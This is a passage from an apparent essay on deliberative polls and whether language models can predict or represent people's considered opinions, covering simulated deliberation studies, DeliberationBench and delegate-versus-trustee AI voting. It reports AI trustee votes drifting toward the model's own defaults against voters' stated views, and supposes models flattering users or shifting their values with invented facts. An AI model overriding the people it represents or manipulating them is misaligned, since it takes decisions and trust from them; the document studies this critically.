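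Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that participants became more insistent on consent after deliberating. American support for letting chatbots use someone's past conversations without telling them fell from 44% to 34%. Support for doing so if users knew about it and could delete their history rose from 67% to 78%. Support for chatbots seeming human rose from 38% to 54% in Spain but fell from 42% to 40% in Germany.

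The forum changed participants' opinions, but much less than the before-and-after figures suggest, because the control groups' opinions changed too. German participants' average rating of a proposal to make chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10, which would be highly significant on its own. But the German control group's rating fell by 0.50, so only 0.19 of the change could be due to the forum, and that was not significant. Chang and colleagues made the same comparison for 36 proposals in each country. Participants' opinions changed significantly more than the control group's on 7 proposals in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. That is 30 of 144 comparisons, when about 7 would be expected by chance.

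Some of the apparent gains in support also came from people who previously had no opinion. In Germany, the share who agreed that entertainment chatbots should favour edgy replies over inoffensive ones rose from 42.3% to 47.7%, while "don't know" fell from 19.2% to 5.3%. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement fell slightly, from about 52% to 50%. A researcher who leaves out the "don't knows" before comparing people with a model would therefore get the direction of change wrong.

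### Changes that cancel out

A change in the total is a *net* change, which can hide a lot of movement by individuals. For a question with two answers,

net change = share who switched to yes − share who switched to no,

while the share of people who changed their minds is the sum of the two. When willingness to pay for renewables rose from 52% to 84% in Texas, at least 32% of participants must have changed their answer. As many as 64% could have, if all 48% who had been unwilling became willing and 16% went the other way.

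Lehr and colleagues found that people who had offered a lot for renewables or efficiency tended to lower their offers, while people who had offered little or nothing tended to raise them. Luskin and colleagues' analysis of the first three polls implies that individual change was very large. For six groups of policy questions, they fitted equations that used people's initial attitudes and final knowledge to predict how much their attitudes changed. On these estimates, two equally knowledgeable participants who began 50 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100 would finish only 5 to 20 points apart on average, depending on the subject. Yet the average attitude towards using renewables shifted by just 3 to 7 points.

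Some of this individual change might have happened without deliberation. If people's first answers contain a lot of random error, as Jenke and King's work suggests, those who score unusually high or low will tend to move towards the average when asked again. The Texas polls had no control group to show how much answers would change without deliberation. Random error affects the net changes less, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

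Changes on different subjects can cancel too. To follow the Dallas participants over time, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined their answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
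| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall score moved only 0.27 to the left because a shift to the right on the economy partly offset much larger shifts to the left on immigration and foreign policy.

### Did the effects last?

Most of the changes in opinion didn't last. By July 2020, ten months after the deliberation weekend, participants had lost about 70% of their shift on immigration and 85% of their shift on the economy. Compared with the control group, they seem to have kept no long-term change in their policy opinions.

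Other effects may have lasted longer. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. The researchers attribute the difference in voting to a "civic awakening". Participants were already slightly more liberal and better educated than the control group at the start, which accounts for some of the difference. But those with fairly moderate views still favoured Biden more than their starting characteristics would predict.

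In Texas, one company surveyed its participants again more than a year later, when it wanted to add 25 to 50 cents to everyone's monthly bill to pay for a wind farm. The participants found this acceptable and thought the company might do more. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the participants' opinions had lasted. The evidence is weak because the company asked for much less than the typical participant had offered, and it had just given them information about the project.

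Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading doesn't undermine a deliberative poll, because it is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of using one to advise a government. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know what Ruth would stand by, which matters because an AI representative might act for her for years.

### Matching one survey and missing the other

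Suppose a model steered towards Republicans gives a probability of 0.23 to supporting the Trans-Pacific Partnership and 0.77 to not supporting it. It matches the Republicans in Dallas perfectly when they arrive. By Sunday, 62% of them support the agreement, and the model's score under the OpinionQA formula has fallen to

1 − |0.23 − 0.62| = 0.61,

although nothing about the model has changed. A model that picked between the two answers at random would have scored 0.73 on arrival and 0.88 on Sunday. On this question, a model with no view at all matches Republicans' considered opinion much better than one that reproduces their stated opinion exactly.

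On many other questions, the two surveys give similar results. In the first three Texas polls, 57 of 127 policy questions showed no statistically significant change, so a model that matched the first survey on those questions would probably have come fairly close on the second. It could still have predicted many individuals' second answers badly, since opposite changes may have cancelled out.

Matching people's answers to an ordinary poll is therefore no evidence that a model matches their considered opinions, unless there is reason to think that deliberation would not change those answers. But before treating considered opinion as the better target, we should ask whether the process that produces it can be trusted.

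### Who persuades whom?

The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people who already have advantages. In American juries, men and people of higher status tend to talk more and have more influence. Even a rule that everyone should speak calmly and give general reasons helps people used to speaking that way. If Ruth gave up her view because a confident lawyer in her group talked over her, her second answer would reflect her own thinking less than her first did.

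Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, raised a different problem, which he called the *law of group polarisation*. After deliberating, groups tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. Members of a group that mostly favours tariffs will hear more arguments for tariffs than against them. They also compare themselves with one another and may shift their views to fit in.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) tested for both problems in *Deliberative Distortions?*, using about 2,600 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They checked whether each group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale, as Sunstein would predict, and whether it moved towards the initial views of more advantaged members, such as men and the better educated. They found no strong or regular tendency towards either. This is good evidence that moderators, balanced briefings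 and private questionnaires prevent the worst distortions, but we can infer little from it about discussions without them. It is weaker evidence against Sanders's concern, because the average shift towards advantaged members' views could be near zero if those members prevailed in some groups and lost ground in others. We also can't learn from people's attitudes whose concerns the group never discussed.

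The Dallas results fit Sunstein's law better than the narrowing gap between the parties suggests. On four of the five subjects, the participants as a whole started to the left of the midpoint and moved further left over the weekend, as the law would predict for a single group with that leaning. They may have moved because they heard more arguments from the left or because those arguments were better, but overall averages can't show which.

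### The influence of the briefing

Whoever writes the briefing decides which facts and options people consider. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of topics, the organisers' framing of the issues, or an unusually eloquent expert could produce some of the changes. But they point out that the eight Texas polls had very similar results even though 231 experts appeared at them, most only once. Among the three polls that shared most of their questions, no two showed the same opinion moving significantly in opposite directions. This is convincing evidence against the concern about eloquent experts, but it is less convincing about framing, because all eight polls had the same basic design and committees drawn from similar interest groups approved the materials.

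In the same polls, opinions about competition between electricity companies show how much the agenda can matter. Participants in the first three polls became less favourable to competition, although the briefings and discussions barely covered it. Competition then became a live political issue, and the later five polls covered it directly. Support rose in some of those and fell in others, and most of the changes were not significant. The declines in the first three polls seem to have been side effects of learning about other things, rather than considered opinions about competition.

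A sponsor can also limit what people deliberate about. Meta chose the four countries for its forum, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, designed and ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. A separate advisory committee vetted the briefing, but all 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues compared concerned how chatbots should behave, and none addressed whether companies like Meta should offer them. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Even if the briefing was unbiased, a different sponsor might have asked different questions.

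### Does the sample speak for anyone else?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that even a perfectly run deliberative poll has no authority over people who didn't take part. At the start, a random sample can claim to speak for the public because its members share the public's views. The more deliberation changes their minds, the less they resemble everyone else, who haven't heard the arguments that persuaded them. If a government adopted the sample's conclusions just because the sample reached them, it would be asking everyone else to defer blindly to a few hundred people.

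Defenders reply that the sample shows what the public would think under good conditions, so its conclusions are in a sense the public's own. That depends on whether the people who attend are like those who don't, including in how they respond to arguments. Only 9.4% of the people pollsters first interviewed for the Meta forum took part. Even if the sample correctly predicts what the public would accept, the public has not actually accepted it. Fishkin and colleagues more modestly treat the participants' judgements as "a recommendation about what should be done". Lafont's objection has little force against a recommendation, since anyone can consider the reasons for it and reject it.

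The objection applies directly to an AI representative. Suppose Ruth's agent argued for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership because 62% of the Republicans in Dallas ended up supporting it. Ruth never authorised those people to decide for her, and 38% of them did not support it, so she might not have either. It would be better for the agent to tell her that many Republicans changed their minds, explain what persuaded them, and ask what she thinks.

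### Better informed, or closer to their interests?

Deliberation seems to inform people. In the Texas polls, the share of factual questions that participants answered correctly rose by an average of 22 percentage points. Lehr and colleagues also found that what participants valued, such as a reliable supply and meeting everyone's basic needs, changed less than their choices between energy sources. Railton's theory of interests would lead one to hope for this pattern. A customer who wants clean, affordable power and learns that insulation is cheaper than a wind farm has corrected a mistake about how to get it, as Lonnie does when he gives up milk for water.

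Some values did change. In each of the first three polls, participants' average rating of the importance of using the cheapest fuel fell from about 8.6 or 8.7 out of 10 to between 7.2 and 7.6. People on lower incomes were more likely than others to say that only volunteers should pay the extra cost of renewables, but fewer of them said so after deliberating. They may have learned how little renewables would add to their bills, or they may have adopted a view that suited better-off customers, as Sanders would fear. To tell which, we would need to know what those households could afford and what they gave up to pay the extra cost.

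Deliberation may even move people's opinions away from their own interests, because it involves thinking about everyone. Fishkin and colleagues' follow-up quotes John Stuart Mill's hope that a citizen who takes part in public decisions will learn "to weigh interests not his own". Suppose Ruth goes to Dallas, hears from a soybean farmer who depends on exports, and decides that the trade agreement would be good for the country even though it might cost her firm its orders. Her new opinion is better informed and perhaps more admirable, but it doesn't make her job any safer. Considered opinion is a better guide than stated opinion to what people think society should do, but it is a guide to what is good for them only if that is the question they were considering.

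Participants' opinions drifted back over the ten months after the weekend, which makes it even harder to decide which answers to rely on. If they drifted back because they forgot the arguments, their answers on the last day of the weekend are the better guide to what they would want on reflection. If they learned more and reconsidered, their later answers are better. Researchers could investigate this by showing people both of their answers, the original briefing and any important news since, and asking which answer they now stand by.

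## Can a model find out what a person would think after reflection?

Deliberative polls take a lot of time and money, so nobody will hold one for every decision Ruth's AI representative might face. A language model might offer a cheaper substitute in several ways. It could simulate people deliberating, without involving them. It could discuss a question with Ruth herself and see whether she changes her mind. Or it could keep asking her what she cares about until it can predict her judgements.

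### Simulating the discussion

A simulated discussion can stand in for a real one only if the simulated people start with realistic opinions and respond to one another. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested for both. They used 640 *personas*, descriptions of invented South Koreans that included age, sex, region, level of education and a short life story. Six models took on each persona and answered eight national survey questions about the environment and the country's low birth rate. Each question offered two positions, such as putting environmental protection or economic growth first.

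With the main model, GPT-6 Sol, the share of a demographic group's personas that chose a position differed from the real group's share by an average of 29 percentage points. The personas also agreed with each other far more than real people did. Practically all of them preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. When the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas reproduced the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, which is about what chance would produce. Answer-order effects don't explain this, because the researchers left out the option letters and varied the order. Personas with only basic demographic facts were about as close to the public as those with full biographies.

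Jang and colleagues then had the personas debate in groups of six, with three on each side of a question, for three rounds. After each round, they privately asked every agent (a model speaking as one persona) which side it was on. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6 Sol's agents changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split turned into a clear majority. To test whether persuasion caused these changes, the researchers ran a control they call a *sealed monologue*, in which the same agents spoke the same number of times but each saw only its own earlier contributions.

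The rooms ended with nearly the same opinions whether the agents debated each other or talked only to themselves. On whether to loosen the income limits for housing loans, an average of 5.70 agents out of six were in favour after debating, and 5.55 after talking to themselves. In five of the six models, the average difference between the two conditions was less than half an agent per room. The other agents had some influence, mostly on the one question that had divided GPT-6 Sol's personas, which was whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. On most questions, though, the agents drifted towards the side that most personas had favoured in the survey, and it hardly mattered whether a room began evenly split, unanimous for that side or unanimous against it.

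When the researchers added one line to the prompt reminding each agent of its starting position before it first spoke, the share that changed sides fell from about half to between 0% and 27%, depending on the model. Someone running such a simulation could therefore use the same arguments to produce a public that is open to persuasion or one that never changes its mind.

Someone reading the transcripts would not notice the problem. Two other models graded the contributions on how well they justified their claims, appealed to the common good and respected other views. The sealed monologues scored at least as high as the debates on all three.

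### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues could not compare invented people's changes of opinion with real ones, so they also simulated an actual deliberative poll. In 2017, South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, suspended work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete. After protests, Moon promised to let a deliberative poll decide whether to finish them.

According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and invited 500, of whom 471 completed the process. For a month, participants studied a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures, and could send questions to experts on both sides. They then spent three days together in October, alternating between presentations, small groups and questions to the experts. Many complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to discuss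 anything properly.

At the end, 59.5% recommended finishing the reactors, and the government followed the recommendation. But the participants had not simply become supporters of nuclear power, since 53.2% also wanted the country to rely on it less, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

Among participants who took a side, the share in favour of resuming construction was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% after the month of study and 59.2% after the three-day meeting. In Texas, steady averages concealed a lot of individual movement. In Korea, they mostly didn't, at least during the three days. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) follows each participant from the first day to the last:

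| Answer on the first day | Halt on the last day | Resume on the last day | No decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 147 | 3 | 3 | 153 |
| Resume | 8 | 198 | 3 | 209 |
| Undecided | 36 | 64 | 9 | 109 |

Only 11 of the 362 people who had taken a side switched to the other, while 100 of the 109 undecided people chose one. There was no control group, so some of the undecided might have made up their minds anyway. Others may have switched sides earlier, during the month of study.

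Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of the first survey, choosing people who matched the panel in their mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent received its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

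| | At the start | After reading | After debating | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel recommended. Only Claude Haiku's starting share was statistically indistinguishable from the panel's. A researcher who checked only that match would have picked Haiku, even though it finished 22 points away from the panel.

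When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming. Giving the reactors a fictional name, to make the case harder to recognise, didn't bring any model's answers more than two points closer to the panel's.

Another test suggests that the agents gave odd weight to who had made an argument. The researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label saying who had made it. With GPT-6 Sol, 18% of agents switched sides when the label attributed the argument to another participant, 34% when it named an expert, 75% when there was no label and 93% when it named the agent itself. In every model, arguments were less persuasive when attributed to a fellow participant. If people behaved like this, there would be little point in bringing them together to discuss an issue.

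However, where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points at the start, the models put them in the correct order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. This was much better than the result with invented personas, perhaps because the agents' profiles included a political party.

This study shows that a cheap simulation, the kind a government or polling company would be tempted to use, can reach the wrong verdict after a plausible debate. It doesn't rule out using a model to forecast considered opinions. The summaries were only about 340 Korean characters each, a few sentences in place of a 70-page book and 11 lectures. The simulation had no moderators and no experts to question. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and gave them only five facts about each person. An agent with a long interview to draw on, like those Park and colleagues built,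 might do much better.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) found that, in American politics, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the opposing party after receiving balanced information, whereas people became less hostile.

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to forecast opinions. Over three rounds, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers couldn't check whether real Koreans would raise the same reasons. But Ruth could still benefit from reading a list of arguments about tariffs, ignoring the silly ones and thinking about the rest.

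### Talking it over with a chatbot

If Ruth discusses tariffs with a model and then answers the survey question again, we learn what she thinks after the discussion, but not whether it improved her opinion or merely changed it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as the standard for judging this. Most people can accept a balanced discussion as a fair way to change someone's mind, even if they disagree about which way the person ought to move. So if conversations with a model shift opinions in the same way as deliberative polls, that is some evidence that the model's influence is benign.

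They recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the Dallas weekend and the American part of Meta's forum. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, and the rest talked about travel. The travel group shows how much ratings change just from chatting with a model and answering twice. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, and participants were free to explore their own views. The discussions averaged about ten minutes.

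Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction in the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and Meta's proposals about chatbots, and it did not appear among the people who talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some of them much more than others. Random error in both sets of results would weaken the measured association, so the true one may be stronger. This probably matters especially for Meta's proposals, because that forum had little measurable effect on Americans' opinions.

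The result is encouraging, but it concerns the average shift on each proposal, and very different changes can produce the same average. Take a proposal that Democrats rate at 7 and Republicans at 3, with equal numbers of each:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| After a deliberative poll | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| After talking to a model | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

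The average falls by 1.5 points either way, so the conversations would match the poll perfectly by this measure. But only the poll brought the parties closer together. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar difference in their data. The gap between the parties narrowed by an average of 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but widened by 0.03 after the conversations, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Opinions overall also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the group that talked about travel.

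One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that models tell users what they want to hear. Another is that a chatbot can't have the same effect as a room full of strangers. A model can describe the soybean farmer Ruth might have met in Dallas, but she doesn't have to explain herself to the farmer face to face over lunch.

Even if the gaps had narrowed too, the process could have been different. In Dallas, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell sharply. A model could lower support by explaining what the bonds would cost, by inventing a cost ten times too high, or by mentioning that most people like the idea less once they think about it. All three might move ratings in the same direction as in Dallas, but only the explanation would give people a good reason to change their minds. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to read the conversations and check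 whether the models got their facts right and presented both sides. They could also test what participants had learned.

One reason Hewitt and colleagues give for not training models to score well on DeliberationBench is that a similar shift in opinion doesn't imply a similar cause. A developer who rewarded the shift would be rewarding whatever produced it, honest or not, and the score would stop being useful evidence. Their other main reason is that a model might sometimes influence people better than a deliberative poll does, for instance by supplying a fact that the briefing left out, and training would penalize it for that. They would rather investigate large differences between the model's effect and the poll's one at a time, and they are most suspicious of those that would benefit the company that made the model.

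The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019, and the facts about tariffs have surely changed too. A model trained to reproduce the Dallas results might steer Ruth towards what people concluded seven years ago about a trade agreement.

### Asking people what they care about

Ruth may not have a settled preference for a model to discover. Psychologists have argued that when people face an unfamiliar choice, they often work out what they prefer in the course of answering. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, designed a system to help them do so. It produces a *reward model*, a program that judges whether an AI system has behaved well and so can guide its training. Developers usually build one reward model from many people's pooled judgements. Blair and colleagues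 built a separate one for each person, in four steps:

1. The user chooses a value, such as respect, and sees a few contrasting examples of an agent's behaviour. They say whether each is respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses what the user is paying attention to and suggests other things they might consider. The user responds, and can go back and revise their answers.
3. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks the user to judge it.
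4. The whole conversation goes into a language model's prompt, and the model judges new examples as it thinks the user would.

For the third step, the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − | p(respectful) − p(disrespectful) |,

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that verdict. An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The system would ask about the former, because it can already guess what the user will say about the latter.

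In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent in a simple computer game was respectful as it gathered apples and rubbish. Each agent had its own orchard. The participants disagreed a lot about what respect required. Some cared mainly about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others looked at whether it cleared rubbish before taking apples. Blair and colleagues counted 12 such considerations, and only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same set. In the other study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

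The comparison system collected judgements and explanations but made no guesses or suggestions. In the apple study, the reflective system was 68% accurate on new examples, compared with 59% without the dialogue. In the car study, it was 65% accurate, compared with 53%. Random guessing would get about 50%. Both studies used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so a current model would probably do better.

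Dialogue isn't always the best use of a person's time, however. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's judgements reached 79%. At the participants' pace, 30 judgements took about 7 minutes, while the dialogue took more than 18. In the apple study, a network trained the same way reached only 59%, so the dialogue was worth the extra time. Dialogue seems to help most when people mean different things by the same word and have judged only a few examples.

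Participants gave the judgements that the system had to predict *after* the dialogue, so it may have scored well partly by persuading people to adopt considerations it had suggested. Blair and colleagues name five people in the apple study who reconsidered their idea of respect because of the system's suggestions. The researchers regard these changes as successful reflection, and some probably were, since a good suggestion can make someone notice what they already cared about. But a suggestion that merely swayed people could raise the score too. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning different suggestions to similar people. If people's final definitions of respect depended heavily on which suggestions they saw, the system would be supplying values rather than identifying ones they already held.

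Models may shift people's values even when they make no suggestions of this kind. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants spent up to ten minutes discussing a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models not to promote any value or recommend a choice. The conversations still temporarily shifted participants' priorities towards values concerning their own interests and away from values concerning their relations with others. If Ruth's agent interviewed her one evening and saved the results, as Habermolt's agents do, it might act for months on priorities that she held only briefly.

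Asking people about their values also doesn't correct their factual mistakes. Blair and colleagues explained the rules of the apple game to everyone beforehand, so people could disagree only about what counted as respectful. With tariffs, people can also disagree about how they work. Ruth could explain clearly that she wants her town to keep its factories, and the system could learn to predict her judgements well, while she still mistakenly believed that foreigners pay the tariff. The system would then have a more detailed record of her stated opinion, but to find out her considered opinion, it would have to inform her as well as question her.

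### Which method could be right about Ruth?

A simulation makes a prediction about Ruth that she has never confirmed. In a conversation, she gives the answer herself, but the model may have influenced it. Careful questioning can reveal the reasons and conditions behind her answer, such as an exemption for plywood, and she can correct the record if it is wrong. That makes questioning the most useful of the three methods for an agent that already has her attention. Simulation is the only one that could help when she isn't available, but it has the weakest evidence behind it.

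None of these studies followed the same people through both a model's procedure and a real deliberation. Jang and colleagues did not have individual answers from the later surveys, the people in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment had not attended the polls, and Blair and colleagues' participants never deliberated with anyone else. A fairly simple experiment would do so. Before a deliberative poll, researchers would interview the participants, have some of them discuss the issues with a model, and record a prediction of each person's final answer. After the poll, they would compare each prediction with the person's actual answer.

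The predictions would have to beat the simple rule that people who have taken a side will keep it. Over the three days in Korea, that rule would have been right for 345 of 362 people, or 95%. A simulation could have added something useful only for the 109 who were undecided, and always guessing "resume" would have been right for 59% of them. In Dallas, at least 39% of Republicans must have changed their answer on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, so the same rule would have been right for at most about 61% of them. Trade is therefore a much better subject for the experiment than the reactors were, and Ruth's answer to the pollster on trade is a weaker guide to where she would end up.

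## Should a model do what people say or what it judges good for them?

Ruth wants higher tariffs, but suppose an agent could predict fairly reliably that she would stop wanting them if she studied tariffs. An agent acting as a delegate would argue for higher tariffs because she says she wants them, while one acting as a trustee would argue for whatever it judged best for her. Political theorists have disagreed for about 250 years about which of these human representatives should do.

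In 1774, Bristol elected two members to the British Parliament. One told voters that his will ought to be subservient to theirs. The other, Edmund Burke, replied in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a member should give constituents' wishes "great weight" and put their interest before his own. But Burke argued that a member also owes them his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

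Burke's main reason was that lawmaking is a matter of reasoning, not will. If voters issue binding instructions, they settle the question before anyone has discussed it, and people who may be 300 miles away overrule those who heard the arguments. This applies fairly well to AI agents. When people joined the discussions of AI safety budgets that Anthis and colleagues organised, their preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points. Some of that change may be random variation from answering twice. Still, an agent bound by what a person said beforehand may keep defending a position the person would have dropped during the discussion.

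Burke also thought that Parliament should serve only the interest of the whole nation, so the member for Bristol should oppose Bristol's wishes if they would harm everyone else. This applies badly to AI agents. If Ruth's agent argued for lower tariffs because they would help soybean farmers, it would not be representing her in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andrew Rehfeld's distinction between whose good a representative aims at and whose judgement the representative relies on. Burke's ideal member uses independent judgement to pursue the good of the nation, but an AI trustee could use its own judgement to pursue only Ruth's good.

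Supporters of binding instructions reply that voters send a representative to do something they could have done themselves. And if every member is supposed to serve the whole nation, why does each district elect its own? In August 1789, while the US House of Representatives was discussing what became the First Amendment, a member named Tucker moved to add a right of the people "to instruct their Representatives", as the *Debate in House of Representatives* records. James Madison's reply is in *Remarks in Congress on Proposed Constitutional Amendments*. People could already tell their representatives what they wanted, Madison said, but representatives had no duty to obey, since voters might instruct them to violate the constitution. The First Amendment contains no such right. (Oddly, the thinker whom the encyclopedia associates most strongly with delegates is Madison.)

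Hanna Pitkin thought both sides were partly right. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, she would judge representatives by the reasons they give for going against people's wishes. A trustee that keeps overruling Ruth therefore owes her an explanation. Burke's constituents in Bristol did not accept his explanation. An editor's note to his speech says that he acted against their wishes, saw that he could not win in 1780 and withdrew, although the editor thinks he was probably right on the issues. A patron then gave him a safe seat. Ruth could dismiss an AI trustee more easily than Bristol could dismiss Burke, but only if she notices that it has been overruling her.

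### A hundred invented voters

In a paper published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Fulay and colleagues tested what happens when a language model acts as a trustee instead of a delegate. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One biography describes Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm in San Diego who plays in a local soccer league.

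Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on 15 policies on behalf of each person. Ten are contested, such as raising the minimum wage and increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, favouring restricting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, requiring vaccination for schoolchildren, putting fluoride in water and keeping tariffs low. Each policy was worded in two opposite ways, so the models voted both on increasing tariffs and on keeping them low.

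The researchers collected three kinds of vote:

- *Default votes.* The model said whether it would support the policy, judging by the benefit to society as a whole. It received no biography.
- *Delegate votes.* The model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. The researchers used five versions of the prompt, such as "How would this person vote on the given issue?"
- *Trustee votes.* The model read the biography and scored, from 0 to 100, how good it would be for that person if the policy passed and if it failed. A formula then turned the scores into a vote.

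In one version of the trustee vote, the model gives each outcome a short-term score and a long-term score. The formula combines them as

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score,

where α is the weight on the short term, and the vote goes to the outcome with the higher U. Suppose the proposal is to keep tariffs low. A model might give "yes" 40 in the short term, because Ruth's firm would lose orders, and 70 in the long term, because she would pay less for goods for many years. It might give "no" 60 and 45. Then

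U(yes) = 40α + 70(1 − α) = 70 − 30α

U(no) = 60α + 45(1 − α) = 45 + 15α,

so the vote is "yes" only if 45α is less than 25, which means that α must be below about 0.56. With equal weights, "yes" wins by 55 to 52.5. If the model had guessed 60 instead of 70 for the long-term score, "no" would have won by 52.5 to 50. The researchers choose α, so nothing in the formula reflects how much Ruth herself cares about the future.

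In the other version, the model scores each of the next six five-year periods, and the formula is

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

Here α works the opposite way, with a higher value giving more weight to the future. Suppose "yes" scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70 over the six periods, while "no" scores 60, 55, 50, 45, 45 and 45. When α is 1, "yes" wins by 360 to 300. When α is 0.5, "no" wins by about 110 to 95. With the short- and long-term formula, Ruth's votes were reversed, "no" at 1 and "yes" at 0.5. Fulay and colleagues average the two versions in their charts, so they presumably reversed one scale first. Anyone reusing the formulas could easily get this wrong.

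### Closer to the experts, and closer to the model

Trustee votes that favoured the long term usually agreed with the experts more often than delegate votes did. Agreement was 17 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet and 4 points higher for Claude Haiku. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

On the contested policies, there was no expert position to move towards, and the votes moved towards the model's own default instead:

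| Votes on contested policies | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
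| Incomes over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Nearly all of the overall change comes from the Republicans. They make up 36% of the profiles, so their rise of 43 points adds about 15.5 points to the total (0.36 × 43), and the changes in the other two groups roughly cancel out. The models' defaults lean liberal. For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% in the delegate votes to 92% in the trustee votes.

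Fulay and colleagues describe this shift as bias. Some of it probably is, but a policy can also be good for someone who opposes it. Margaret Thompson, one of the invented voters, is a Republican in poor health who helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it gave the pension 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it. She might well be better off with the pension. Some trustee votes also moved away from the default. By default, Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage, but it supported the increase in 64% of its delegate votes and 72% of its trustee votes.

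Fulay and colleagues present the choice between delegates and trustees largely as one between short-term preferences and long-term interests. Margaret's case doesn't fit that description, because "yes" scores higher than "no" whatever the value of α. Even a trustee that considered only the next few months would vote for the pension. The two votes differ because GPT-4o's reasons for its trustee scores include her medical bills and her family's finances but not her belief that people should provide for themselves. If that belief is about how society should work rather than about her own finances, it has no obvious place in a score for her personal benefit.

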